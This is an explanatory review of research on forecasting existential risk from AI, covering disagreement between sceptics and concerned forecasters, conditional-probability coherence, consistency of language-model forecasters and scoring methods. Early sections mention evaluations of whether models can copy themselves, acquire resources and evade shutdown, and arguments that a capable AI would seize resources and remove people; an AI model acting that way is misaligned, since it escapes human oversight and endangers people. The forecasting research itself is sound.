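### The question that would narrow the gap most

Rosenberg and colleagues paired every sceptic with every concerned participant, making 121 pairs, and calculated how much the answer to each question should narrow each pair's disagreement. The strongest question was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. It was the best question for 49 of the pairs, counting its ten-minute and one-hour versions together.

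For the median pair, the sceptic put the risk of existential catastrophe at 0.2% and the concerned participant at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 points. If METR found these abilities, their estimates would be 0.22% and 30.5%, widening the gap to about 30.3 points. If it didn't, the concerned participant's estimate would fall to 19.4% and the sceptic's would barely change, narrowing the gap to 19.2 points.

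Combining their forecasts gives a 22.2% chance that METR finds the abilities. The expected gap is therefore

0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points

which is about 1 point less than at the start. The researchers, who measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale, put the reduction at 5.35%, or about 1.2 points. Most of it comes from the chance that METR finds nothing and the concerned participant becomes less worried.

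The question matters more for some pairs. One sceptic put the risk of AI catastrophe at 1.1%, and one concerned participant put it at 30%. They could expect the answer to resolve 23% of their disagreement, partly because the sceptic gave the finding a 1% chance and the concerned participant gave it 55%.

The sceptics' low initial estimates also limit how far any question can be expected to move them, since they must think any event that would multiply those estimates is unlikely. The expected reduction can therefore be small even when a particular result would change a sceptic's mind. If METR did find these abilities, the median sceptic's estimate would rise tenfold.

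Questions about regulation did less to narrow disagreement than the best questions about capabilities. None of the five regulation questions would narrow the median pair's disagreement by more than 0.1%. In expectation, the question about the pause would widen it by about 1.5%, and the one about the Muehlhauser policies by about 7%. Disagreement can widen because the concerned group becomes more worried when it learns that a policy it would find reassuring won't happen, while the sceptics' estimates hardly change.

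### Severe harm over a thousand years

The two groups' forecasts were much closer when the institute asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over a longer period. Besides extinction, these included AI reducing the population by more than half and AI causing average life satisfaction to fall below 4 out of 10. The median concerned participant gave a 40% chance that at least one would happen within a thousand years, and the median sceptic gave 30%.

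| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time before 3023 | 40% | 30% |

The periods don't add up to the totals because each figure is a separate median.

The wider definition seems to account for more of the convergence than the longer period does. The concerned group's final median was over 160 times the sceptics' for existential catastrophe by 2100, but less than five times as high for the wider set of outcomes by the same date. Most of the sceptics' 7.6% must come from outcomes that people survive, because their median forecasts for the different ways AI might cause extinction by 2100 were all 0.03% or lower.

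The two groups also disagreed about whether AI would kill most of humanity, not just about whether a few people would survive. The median concerned participant gave a 32% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, while the median sceptic gave 1%.

The table also suggests that the two groups agree about when powerful AI will arrive but disagree about when it will displace humans as the main force shaping the future. Both groups expected AI to outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields of cognitive work by 2100, with a median probability of 88% in the concerned group and 90% among the sceptics. The median date for displacement was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics, and three of the 11 sceptics answered "never".

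A condition such as "AGI by 2070" fixes only the first of these dates. The sceptics could accept it and still expect people to stay in charge for centuries. They argued that some important tasks would still need humans, that robots would improve more slowly than software, and that society might choose not to use powerful AI widely. The median sceptic gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, compared with 4% for the median concerned participant.

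### The same test applied to economic forecasts

Participants in the collaboration also disagreed about how a year of more than 15% world economic growth before 2070 would affect the risk of existential catastrophe. Ten of the 22 thought it would raise the risk, eight thought it would lower it, and four expected no net effect. Some thought such growth would show that people could control powerful AI, while others took it as a sign that dangerous AI was coming.

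Karger and colleagues examined a similar disagreement with a larger sample in their 2026 study of AI's economic effects. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy professionals, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Respondents estimated the probability of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and forecast outcomes such as economic growth in 2030 and 2050 under each scenario.

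The researchers then used a variance decomposition to estimate how much of the spread in the forecasts came from disagreement about which scenario will happen, and how much came from disagreement about what would follow in a given scenario.

For this, the researchers needed each person's full range of expectations, not only a best guess. On the main questions, respondents gave low, middle and high forecasts, both overall and for rapid progress, and the researchers fitted a probability distribution to each set of three. They could then calculate what each person must expect if progress is not rapid, much as McCaslin and colleagues did for the risk of extinction if an event doesn't happen. For example, an economist who expects 2.5% growth overall and 3.5% under rapid progress, and gives rapid progress a 14% chance, must expect growth of (2.5 − 0.14 × 3.5) / 0.86, or about 2.3%, if progress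 is not rapid.

The researchers calculated the spread of each person's forecast without rapid progress in a similar way, but some answers made this impossible. For example, someone's overall forecast might have a standard deviation of 1 point, and therefore a variance of 1. If that person gives rapid progress a 20% chance, and their forecast for that scenario has a standard deviation of 3 points, the scenario alone contributes at least 0.2 × 3², or 1.8, which is more than the overall variance. Depending on the question and the year, 11% to 21% of the economists' answers were inconsistent in this way.

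Karger and colleagues conclude that long-run forecasts differ mainly because forecasters disagree about the economic effects of highly capable AI, and less because they disagree about the pace of progress. This contradicts Cunningham's 2025 argument that forecasters mostly agree about the economics and disagree about the AI.

The published averages suggest why. A quarter of the economists gave rapid progress a chance of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. For the economist in the example above, moving from 6.7% to 20% would raise expected growth by only about 0.16 percentage points. By contrast, when both assumed rapid progress, the median economist forecast 3.5% growth around 2050 and the median AI professional forecast 5.3%, a gap of 1.8 points. Their overall forecasts were 2.5% and 3%, only half a point apart.

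Overall forecasts can therefore hide disagreement about a scenario that most respondents think unlikely.

The outcomes in this study are economic, so the result doesn't directly apply to forecasts of catastrophe. The scenarios also describe AI only in 2030, so two people who assume the same scenario may expect very different progress by 2050. In explaining their forecasts, the economists often mentioned policy responses and delays in adopting new technology. Some of the disagreement that the decomposition classifies as being about effects is probably about later progress and regulation.

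### What else divides the two sides

*Why They Disagree*, a working paper about debates over AI risk on Lex Fridman's podcast, classifies each side's premises as definitional, factual, causal or moral. A condition about dates or policy settles a factual premise, but much of the dispute in the adversarial collaboration was about causal premises, such as whether a very capable AI would develop goals that lead it to kill people.

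Concerned participants argued that an AI with almost any ambitious goal would have reason to seize resources and remove people who might interfere. The sceptics accepted that this could happen but saw no strong reason to think it likely. They pointed out that violence and deception have drawbacks, and that an AI trained on human data might well learn human values. They also thought killing everyone would be very hard, even for an advanced AI.

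The groups also started from different assumptions. One concerned participant observed that sceptics tend to list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out, multiply their probabilities and get a small chance of extinction, while concerned participants tend to list the things that must go right for humanity to survive and get a small chance of survival. Both methods are valid if each step's probability is conditional on the earlier steps. But people who assume that survival is normal may look for different steps from people who assume that a more intelligent species usually displaces a less intelligent one.

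Each group also trusted its own kind of expert. Among the questions due to be settled by 2030, the most informative for the concerned group was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates of the risk. If they did, the concerned median would fall to 6%, while the sceptics' would stay at 0.10%. The sceptics would learn most from whether the median superforecaster in the XPT came to put the risk of extinction at 5% or more. Participants probably saw such changes of mind as a sign of new evidence, but they mostly expected good evidence to persuade people who reason as they do.

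Disagreement about when powerful AI will arrive and which policies will be adopted by 2030 therefore explains little of this dispute. Disagreement about how long people will stay in control after it arrives explains more, but that is hard to separate from disagreement about whether AI systems will remain obedient. Someone who expects them to remain obedient will therefore expect people to stay in control for longer.

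## Why do answers under different conditions fail to add up?

A forecaster who estimates the risk of catastrophe, the chance of early AGI and the risk of catastrophe given early AGI can easily give three numbers that can't all be right. Researchers can catch this by checking each person's answers. A group's averages or medians can also contradict each other even when every member's answers are consistent, and this explains one of the largest mismatches in the conditional trees study.

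### The basic test

By the law of total probability, the overall risk is the risk from futures in which the condition holds plus the risk from futures in which it doesn't. Neither part can be negative, so

P(U) ≥ P(U|c) × P(c)

The right-hand side is the probability that the condition and the outcome both happen. Extinction after early AGI is one of the ways extinction could happen, so it can't be more likely than extinction in general.

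Suppose a respondent puts the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, the chance of AGI by 2040 at 50%, and the extinction risk if AGI arrives by 2040 at 10%. The last two numbers alone imply an overall risk of at least 5%. For the total to be 3%, the risk without AGI by 2040 would have to be (3% − 5%) / 0.5, or −4%.

The respondent could fix this inconsistency by raising the overall risk to at least 5%, lowering the risk given early AGI to at most 6%, or lowering the chance of early AGI to at most 30%. These are quite different changes in belief, and the arithmetic doesn't show which original number was wrong.

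A researcher could instead look for the smallest change that makes the answers consistent. If the 50% chance of early AGI stays fixed, the overall risk can rise from 3% to 4% and the joint probability can fall from 5% to 4%. The risk given early AGI is then 8% and the risk without it is zero, which the respondent probably doesn't believe. The result also depends on how the researcher measures the size of a change. Measuring it proportionally would put both numbers at about 3.9%. *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) compares many such methods, including some that repair and combine several people's judgments in one step.

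There is also an upper limit, because the risk without the condition can't exceed 100%:

P(U) ≤ P(U|c) × P(c) + P(not c)

This limit matters mainly when very worried people are asked about a favorable condition. Someone who gives a treaty a 70% chance and puts the risk with it at 20% can't consistently put the overall risk above 44% (0.7 × 20% + 30%), even if they think catastrophe is certain without the treaty. If they said 60%, their answers would pass the first test but still contradict each other.

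### Checking and revising

McCaslin and colleagues built the lower limit into their conditional trees survey. When a respondent's answers to a question violated the limit, the software displayed a prompt to revise them, but only once per question. The researchers contacted anyone whose answers still violated the limit at the end.

The researchers report that forecasters often struggled at first to give coherent answers. They typically made the mistake described above, giving extinction together with some earlier event a higher probability than extinction overall. In the interviews, one person also gave incoherent probabilities for three events, and the researchers left those out when they averaged the interviewees' updates.

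Prompting respondents to revise their answers removes the contradiction but may not correct the error behind it, because a respondent in a hurry may change whichever number is easiest to change. Answers that barely pass the software's check can also be odd. If the respondent above raised the overall risk to 5%, the answers would just pass, but they would imply almost no risk without AGI by 2040. Showing people this implied figure would probably help more than telling them that they have passed.

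### A group can fail when its members pass

One person's relative risk can't exceed 1/P(c), but a group's average relative risk can exceed the limit calculated from its average P(c). The superforecasters' averages did so for both AI-related deaths and administrative disempowerment by AI. For disempowerment, their average relative risk was 13.4, but the limit at their average P(c) of 16% is 6.25.

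None of the eight superforecasters held this view. One gave the event a 0.5% chance and said it would raise the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10%, a hundredfold increase. The other seven gave the event an average chance of 18% and, on average, didn't change their estimates of extinction risk. The average relative risk is therefore (100 + 7 × 1) / 8, or about 13.4.

The outlier's answers are coherent, since 0.5% times 10% is 0.05%, half of that person's overall risk of 0.1%. McCaslin and colleagues considered whether the answers reflected a slip such as a misplaced decimal, but concluded that they were probably a genuine opinion. Learning the answer to the question would, in expectation, remove 25% of this person's uncertainty about extinction, compared with an average of roughly 0.5% for the other seven.

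### Do the XPT medians fit together?

The survey after the XPT is harder to judge because the published figures are medians. Assuming AGI by 2070, superforecasters put human extinction by 2100 at 1% and AI experts put it at 6%. In the tournament, the same people had put extinction from AI at 0.225% and 2%, respectively. To pass the basic test, the superforecasters would have to give AGI by 2070 at most a 22.5% chance (0.225/1), and the experts at most about 33% (2/6).

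Hadshar reports three forecasts that could be used as the probability of AGI. The later survey asked for this probability directly, using the same definition of AGI as the conditional question. Tournament participants forecast whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by a given year that AGI exists. They also forecast when a single AI system would first pass a two-hour Turing test, answer questions in many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and quickly learn a difficult Atari game.

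The table shows the lowest overall risk consistent with each forecast. AGI by 2046, 2050 or 2060 is also AGI by 2070, so the tournament's figures for those earlier dates are minimums for 2070.

| Group | Forecast used for AGI | Chance | Lowest possible risk | Stated risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | AGI by 2070, later survey | 13% | 0.13% | 0.225% |
| Superforecasters | Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 21% | 0.21% | 0.225% |
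| Superforecasters | Advanced AI system by 2060 | 50% | 0.5% | 0.225% |
| AI experts | AGI by 2070, later survey | 20% | 1.2% | 2% |
| AI experts | Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 46% | 2.8% | 2% |
| AI experts | Advanced AI system by 2046 | 50% | 3% | 2% |

Both groups pass with the later survey's AGI forecasts. With the tournament's forecasts, the experts fail on both questions and the superforecasters fail on one. The superforecasters pass narrowly on the Bostrom question, but that result may not hold. They gave a 75% chance that Bostrom would affirm AGI by 2100. If the chance rises steadily from 21% in 2050, it reaches about 43% by 2070, and the lowest possible risk would then be 0.43%, nearly twice what they said.

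The later survey's forecasts are the fairest to use because they share a definition and a date with the conditional question. That definition is demanding, since an AI could pass a Turing test and learn an Atari game without being able to replace human workers. This may be why superforecasters gave AGI by 2070 only a 13% chance, after earlier giving a 21% chance that Bostrom would affirm it by 2050. But the respondents also differed, with only five AI experts answering the Bostrom question and 23 answering the later survey.

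Some respondents may also have changed their minds between the surveys, since ChatGPT came out while the later one was running. The conditional question didn't name AI as the cause of extinction, so some of the 1% and 6% may be risk from other causes. That would make the answers more likely to fail to add up even if respondents were consistent.

Even with identical wording, medians couldn't settle the matter. Here are three invented respondents whose answers all pass the test:

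| Respondent | P(c) | P(U given c) | P(U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| B | 10% | 2% | 0.25% |
| C | 50% | 1% | 0.6% |
| Median | 50% | 1% | 0.25% |

The medians imply a risk of at least 0.5%, twice the median overall risk, because one person thinks the condition is likely and a different person thinks it is dangerous. Forecasters whose own answers are incoherent can also produce medians that fit together. The XPT medians therefore can't show whether the forecasters were coherent, which would require comparing each person's own answers.

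### Why one person's answers clash

Psychologists have a well-developed account of why a detailed question can draw out more probability than a general one. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in *Support Theory* (1994) that people judge descriptions of events, and that two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. In their model, the judged probability that A is true rather than B is

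P(A, B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)]

where s, the support, is how strong the evidence for a description seems. Unpacking a description into its parts tends to increase its total support, because the parts remind people of possibilities they had overlooked or had given too little weight. In one of their experiments, students gave a 58% probability that a randomly chosen death had a natural cause. When students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the probabilities added up to 73%.

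"Extinction from AI by 2100" covers many possible events. A question that assumes AGI by 2040, or an AI that seizes resources, describes one of them in more detail. Respondents may then notice dangers they left out of their overall estimate, so that estimate is lower than their conditional answers imply. The same effect may have contributed to the rise in two superforecasters' estimates around the time of the 16-scenario survey.

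The error that McCaslin and colleagues saw is called the conjunction fallacy, which means judging two events together to be more likely than one of them alone. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Tversky and Daniel Kahneman describe finding it among professional forecasters. At a forecasting conference in 1982, one group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the next year. Another group estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations. The typical answers were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. The invasion supplies a reason for the suspension, just as a condition such as early AGI can supply a reason for extinction.

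Some clashes can occur without bias, because people's answers vary from one occasion to the next. The superforecasters in the trees study judged the same questions twice, first in about a minute and later in about 20 minutes. For the questions about 2050 and 2070, their average probability for the events rose from 19% to 28%, and the correlation between their quick and careful answers was only 0.5. Their estimates of extinction given the events were much more stable, with a correlation of 0.92. A rise from 19% to 28% increases P(U|c) × P(c) by almost half, which is easily enough to turn a pass into a failure if P(U) stays the same.

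Splitting a forecast into steps can also push the result down. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith broke the argument for catastrophe by 2070 into six premises. He gave them probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, each conditional on the premises before it, which multiply to about 5%. Carlsmith warned that this format might bias the total downwards because people may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, or may forget to update on the earlier premises when they judge the later ones. A catastrophe could also happen in a way that the premises don't cover. He later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

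Small errors build up quickly in such a chain. If someone understates each of six probabilities by a tenth, the product is 0.9⁶, or 53%, of what it should be. Failing to update on earlier steps can cause an even larger error. If companies deploy dangerous AI despite visible problems, oversight is probably weak, so a forecaster who assumes they do should raise the estimate for every later step.

Unpacking extinction into many routes therefore tends to inflate its estimated probability, while chaining many hurdles along one route tends to shrink it. Coherent answers can contain either bias, because multiplying the probabilities of the six premises correctly doesn't make those probabilities accurate.

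### Are coherent forecasters more accurate?

Giving more weight to people whose answers fit together may improve forecasts if incoherent answers are a sign of careless thinking. Christopher Karvetski and three colleagues tested this in *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (2013). They asked people for extra, logically related probabilities, adjusted each person's answers until they were consistent, and gave more weight to those whose answers had needed less adjustment. This improved accuracy by up to 30% over a simple average.

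An earlier study that included conditional forecasts reached a similar result. Guanchun Wang, Sanjeev Kulkarni and colleagues (2011), in *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment*, used nearly half a million estimates about the 2008 US presidential election from about 16,000 people. They adjusted the forecasts for coherence and weighted the forecasters by credibility, which they judged partly by how coherent each forecaster was. This method did better than simple averaging.

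It is less clear which answer to change when two answers clash. In *On the Provenance of Judgments of Conditional Probability*, Jiaying Zhao, Anuj Shah and Daniel Osherson (2009) showed people brief scenes of shapes and asked about the probabilities in them. People's direct estimates of a conditional probability often differed from the figure implied by their other answers, and the direct estimates were closer to the truth. So a researcher who recalculates the conditional probability from the other answers may be discarding the better estimate.

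These results probably don't transfer easily to forecasts of extinction. The researchers could check answers against known outcomes, but nobody will be able to check most extinction forecasts before 2100. Also, when a survey asks people to revise their answers until they pass a coherence check, as the trees survey did, the final answers differ little in coherence. Any weights based on coherence would have to come from the first answers.

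The choice of measure could also favour one side of the debate. Suppose a sceptic puts the overall risk at 0.1% but gives answers that imply at least 0.5%, while the respondent from the first example says 3% but implies at least 5%. The sceptic's answers are off by a factor of five and the other respondent's by a factor of less than two, but in percentage points the sceptic is off by 0.4 and the other respondent by 2. A weighting scheme based on percentage points would therefore treat the sceptic as more coherent.

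### Consistency checks on AI forecasters

Coherence is useful to researchers who study AI forecasts because they can measure it without waiting for the events. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) devised ten checks and scored each failure by the profit that a bettor could guarantee by trading against the forecasts. For example, if a model gives each of the two main US parties a 60% chance of winning the presidency, a bettor can make money whoever wins.

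One check used the definition of conditional probability. Each model separately forecast the probability of one event, of a second event given the first, and of both together. The product of the first two probabilities should equal the third. Models that did better on this check were also more accurate. By the betting measure, the correlation between inconsistency and forecasting error was 0.92 on questions from prediction markets and 0.71 on questions based on news articles. A check based on the law of total probability tracked accuracy much less reliably, with correlations between −0.11 and 0.77 depending on the questions and the measure. Paleka and colleagues point out that part of the link may exist because better models are better at both forecasting and staying consistent.

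The researchers built a forecaster that asked a model related questions and adjusted its answers so that nobody could make a guaranteed profit by betting against them. The adjusted answers were more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but not reliably more accurate. A model can even pass several of the checks by answering 50% to every question.

Later work had more success by using the reasons behind the forecasts. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, trained a small language model to read the reasoning behind a set of related forecasts and revise them together. This cut inconsistency by 82% to 90% and forecasting error by 9.3%. Moving the numbers to the nearest consistent set removed every contradiction but cut the error by only 2.8%. When the researchers withheld the reasoning from their trained model, it cut the error by 2.7%. They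 tested opposite, nested and mutually exclusive outcomes, but not conditional forecasts. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites several other studies in which training made language models more coherent.

Consistency also depends on whether related questions are asked together. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested three models on sets of related questions about future events. When the models answered each question in a separate chat, they broke the rules of probability in more than half of cases for almost every model and rule. In a single conversation, where the models could see their earlier answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke the rules in 10% of cases and Gemma 4 in one of 30. People may also be more consistent when they can see their earlier answers, which is a reason to ask for P(U), P(c) and P(U|c) on the same page rather than months apart, as happened with the XPT.

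*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) directly tested whether newer models' estimates obey the law of total probability. Each problem described some evidence, such as a news source's track record, and had an exact correct answer. In separate calls, the models estimated the probability of a claim, the probability of each possible explanation, and the probability of the claim given each explanation. For the two most coherent models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the direct estimate of the claim's probability differed from the one calculated from the other estimates by an average of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points, respectively.

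Potash also reworded some questions to separate unstable answers from contradictory ones. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, but GLM's came mostly from answers that changed with the wording, so averaging several attempts would reduce it. Gemini's contradictions mostly persisted across wordings.

In all seven models, larger gaps between the direct answer and the total built from conditional parts went with larger errors, but the models differed in which answer was more accurate. When Gemini's two answers were far apart, the total was closer to the truth in 64% of cases. For Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the direct answer tended to be closer. The problems were artificial, not forecasts of catastrophe, but the results undercut the assumption that an estimate built from conditional parts must beat a direct one.

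### The dispute over LEAP's scenario question

Conditional forecasts sometimes fail to add up because a survey hasn't collected the probability of each scenario, which is needed to combine the forecasts into an overall risk. LEAP's experts put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 at 2% under slow progress and 10% under rapid progress. LEAP's first survey seems to provide probabilities for two of the scenarios, 28% for slow progress and 23% for rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute's report and online summary described these figures as the chances that experts gave to the scenarios.

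The survey's scenario figures are the shares of the panel that respondents expected to choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match. A critic objected that such a share isn't the same as a probability. Suppose a respondent sees a 51% chance of unmistakably rapid progress and a 49% chance of almost none. Nearly everyone on the panel would choose "rapid" in the first case, and almost no one would in the second. The respondent could reasonably answer 51% for "rapid", the average of the two cases, or close to 100%, the most likely result. An employee of the institute had urged the critic to treat the figures as probabilities. The employee, who had also answered the survey, conceded having misread the question as asking for the chance that each scenario would get the most votes.

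The critic also objected to the words "best matching", because the slow scenario would still be the closest of the three if AI hardly improved by 2030. The critic thought the choice of scenarios might steer respondents towards expecting more progress, and that only a test with different wording could show whether it had.

One of the report's authors, not speaking officially for the institute, replied that the panel could understand a best-match question and that no short list of scenarios can cover everything. Asking people to predict the panel's later judgment also makes it possible to reward accurate answers, which is hard when the outcome is as vague as "rapid progress". The author agreed to add the words "best matching" to the results in the paper and to state more clearly that the question is about the panel's future opinion. With that qualifier, the author still considered it fair to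 call the figures probabilities.

The revision accounts for futures that fall outside the three descriptions, but not for the difference between a share of votes and a probability. One forecaster might be certain that AI in 2030 will be slightly beyond the moderate scenario, and expect 23% of the panel to call that rapid. Another might see a 23% chance of progress so fast that the whole panel calls it rapid, and otherwise expect no votes for rapid. Both would answer 23%. If both put the risk of catastrophe at 10% under rapid progress and 3% otherwise, the second forecaster's overall risk is 0.23 × 10% + 0.77 × 3%, or about 4.6%. The first doesn't expect the rapid scenario at all, so their overall risk is about 3%.

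The 28% and 23% therefore can't serve as weights for LEAP's catastrophe forecasts, even with a published forecast for moderate progress. In the slow scenario, respondents to the catastrophe question also assumed the AI that the scenario describes, whereas a vote for "slow" in 2030 could also mean that AI had stalled well short of it. To calculate an overall risk, the institute would need scenarios that together cover every level of progress, and it would need to ask the people who gave the conditional forecasts how likely each scenario is.

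## Why is it hard to forecast under a condition one thinks unlikely?

A forecaster may be able to put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 2% and still have little idea how dangerous AGI would be if it came that soon. They have to imagine a world they don't expect to see, and a tiny change in one of their probabilities can double their estimate of the danger. The estimate will also probably never be scored, because the condition probably won't be met. But unlikely conditions are sometimes met. In 2022, superforecasters in the XPT gave only a 2.3% chance to the gold-medal performance that AI systems achieved at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025.

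### Imagining the world in which the condition holds

Suppose a forecaster expects AGI around 2060 because she thinks that current methods can't produce it and that better ones will take decades to find. If she has to assume AGI by 2030 for a survey, she must work out which of her beliefs would have to be wrong. Current methods might be good enough after all, or someone might be about to find a much better one.

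If a forecaster gives AGI a 2% chance of arriving by 2030, her estimate of the risk of extinction in that case depends on how she thinks AGI would arrive. Suppose she divides the 2% into a 1.5% chance that current methods are enough and a 0.5% chance of a sudden breakthrough. If she puts the risk of extinction at 4% in the first case and 20% in the second, her conditional forecast is (1.5 × 4% + 0.5 × 20%) / 2, or 8%. If she swaps the two chances, it is 16%. The chance of AGI by 2030 is 2% either way, so she has probably never had a reason to think about how it divides.

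A forecaster who expects late AGI may have to revise other beliefs when she is asked to assume AGI by 2030. If she expects it late because she thinks technology rarely advances in sudden jumps, she may expect governments to have time to react for the same reason. Under the assumption of AGI by 2030, she should be less confident that sudden jumps are rare and that governments will have time.

A forecaster also has to consider what else could change before the condition comes true. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) makes this point about a mask mandate that begins a year after the forecast. The forecaster has to estimate the mandate's effect in every situation the pandemic might have reached by then and average the results. For AGI in 2030, the possible situations would differ in who the developers are, what safeguards they use and how the United States and China get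 along.

### Dividing one small number by another

P(U|c) is the joint probability, P(U and c), divided by P(c), so it is very sensitive to small errors when c is unlikely. Suppose a forecaster gives a 0.1% chance that AGI arrives by 2030 and AI later causes extinction, and a 2% chance that AGI arrives by 2030. The conditional risk is 0.1/2, or 5%. If they lower the chance of AGI by 2030 to 1% and keep the joint probability the same, the conditional risk doubles to 10%. Few people can tell whether they believe 1% or 2%. An error of one percentage point would hardly matter with a likelier condition, since 2.5% divided by 50% is 5% and 2.5% divided by 49% is 5.1%.

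In the conditional trees study, the superforecaster who made a hundredfold update gave the event a 0.5% chance. If the superforecaster had given it a 1% chance and kept the same joint probability, the update would have been fiftyfold.

Forecasters can estimate the conditional risk directly instead of dividing one small probability by another, but then their other answers do little to reveal an error. If someone puts the overall risk at 1% and the probability of the condition at 2%, any conditional forecast up to 50% is consistent with those numbers. Raising that forecast from 5% to 50% would add only 0.9 percentage points to the overall risk. If the condition had a 50% probability, the same change would add 22.5 points, and the forecaster would probably notice.

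The form of a question can also greatly change the very small probabilities people give. The public put the chance of extinction at either 5% or 1 in 15 million, depending on how the question was asked. In the discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, an employee, speaking personally, expected a smaller effect on XPT participants, because experts mostly had settled views already and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A commenter replied that the effect could be far smaller and still change the estimates a thousandfold. The employee said that forecasting low probabilities was "very little studied", and Karger later told 80,000 Hours that researchers don't know how to elicit such forecasts.

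The wording may change the conditional forecast, because there is no particular reason to expect it to shrink the joint probability and the condition's probability in the same proportion.

### Conditional pairs, markets and annulment

The Metaculus series on extinction uses conditional pairs, a format Metaculus (2023) introduced the year before. The condition is the "parent" question and the outcome is the "child". In one early example, the parent was whether Microsoft's search engine, Bing, would have at least 5% of the market by March 2024, and the child was whether the value of Google's owner, Alphabet, would fall below $1 trillion. The community gave Alphabet a 56% chance of falling below $1 trillion if Bing reached 5% and a 44% chance if it didn't.

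Once the parent question is settled, Metaculus scores the forecast for the branch that happened and annuls the other, leaving it unscored. Metaculus later allowed child questions about dates and quantities, but the parent must still have a yes-or-no answer.

Conditional prediction markets work in much the same way. People trade on the outcome in two markets, one for each branch, and traders in the market for the branch that doesn't happen normally get their stakes back.

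It is fair to annul a conditional forecast when its condition doesn't occur, because forecasters shouldn't lose points over an outcome that couldn't be tested. But if a site asks 100 conditional questions and each condition has a 2% chance of occurring, it will be able to score forecasts on only about two of them, on average. If the conditions are independent, there is a 13% chance that it will score none.

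A conditional forecast can be scored only if its condition comes true, so unlikely conditions make it nearly impossible to measure calibration, or whether events given a 5% chance happen about 5% of the time. Suppose a forecaster always says 5% when the right answer is 10%. In 100 scored forecasts, about ten of the events should happen instead of five, and that difference could be luck. Getting 100 scores would take about 5,000 questions with 2% conditions. Questions about AI are also far from independent. If AGI arrives by 2030, many unlikely conditions may come true together, and the forecasts that are scored will all describe the same world.

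Forecasters also have little reason to work hard on these questions. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the true probability is p and the forecaster says q, correcting the forecast improves the expected score by

(p − q)²

Correcting a forecast from 5% to 10% improves the expected score by 0.0025 if the question is scored. If there is only a 2% chance that it will be scored, the expected improvement falls to 0.00005. Correcting an ordinary forecast from 50% to 60% improves the expected score by 0.01, which is 200 times as much, so a forecaster who wants a good overall score does better to spend time on the ordinary question. Traders face a similar problem, because they may tie up money for years and then most likely just get it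 back.

### Scoring forecasts of extinction

Even if the unlikely condition comes true, forecasters will be paid or scored only if humanity survives. Someone who cares only about their score should therefore put the risk of extinction at 0%, whatever they believe. And with a deadline of 2100, many of today's forecasters won't live to see the result.

Reciprocal scoring avoids this problem. Organisers divide people with good forecasting records into separate teams and reward each person for predicting the other team's median forecast. Participants can learn their scores within days.

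Karger, Monrad and colleagues explain the incentives with three imaginary forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. They win a prize only if they all give the same number. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modelling. Once they agree on one of these answers, nobody gains by changing theirs alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the careful work, their best chance of matching her is to do it too.

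In the researchers' formal model, each forecaster tries to maximise

−α(f − θ)² − π(f − f̄)² − C(e)

Here f is their forecast, θ is the truth and f̄ is the average of everyone's forecasts. The weight α is how much the forecaster cares about being right, π is the size of the prize for matching the others, and C(e) is the cost of effort. The best forecast is a weighted average of what the forecaster thinks is true and what they expect others to say. The model assumes that each person has independent, unbiased information, so these two numbers are the same and the forecaster does best by reporting honestly. But if everyone shares the same mistake, they can all earn prizes for repeating it.

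In June 2021, the researchers tested the method on 1,284 people, who answered ten questions about matters such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices at the end of the month. One group competed to be closest to the real results, and another to be closest to the estimates of a panel of superforecasters. A third group could win a prize only by lottery. The first two groups' middle estimates were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the lottery group's. When people's full range of estimates was scored, the group that predicted the superforecasters did slightly worse than the one that predicted the results.

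So reciprocal scoring can get people to take ordinary short-range questions seriously, but the experiment didn't test forecasts about the distant future or under unlikely conditions.

For questions about years after 2030, the XPT used reciprocal scoring, in which participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted those of the experts and superforecasters. Hadshar reports that the participants who best predicted others' forecasts were less worried about AI. Among the top fifth of superforecasters by reciprocal score, the median risk of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. Among the top fifth of experts, only five people, it was 0.24%, compared with 3% for all experts.

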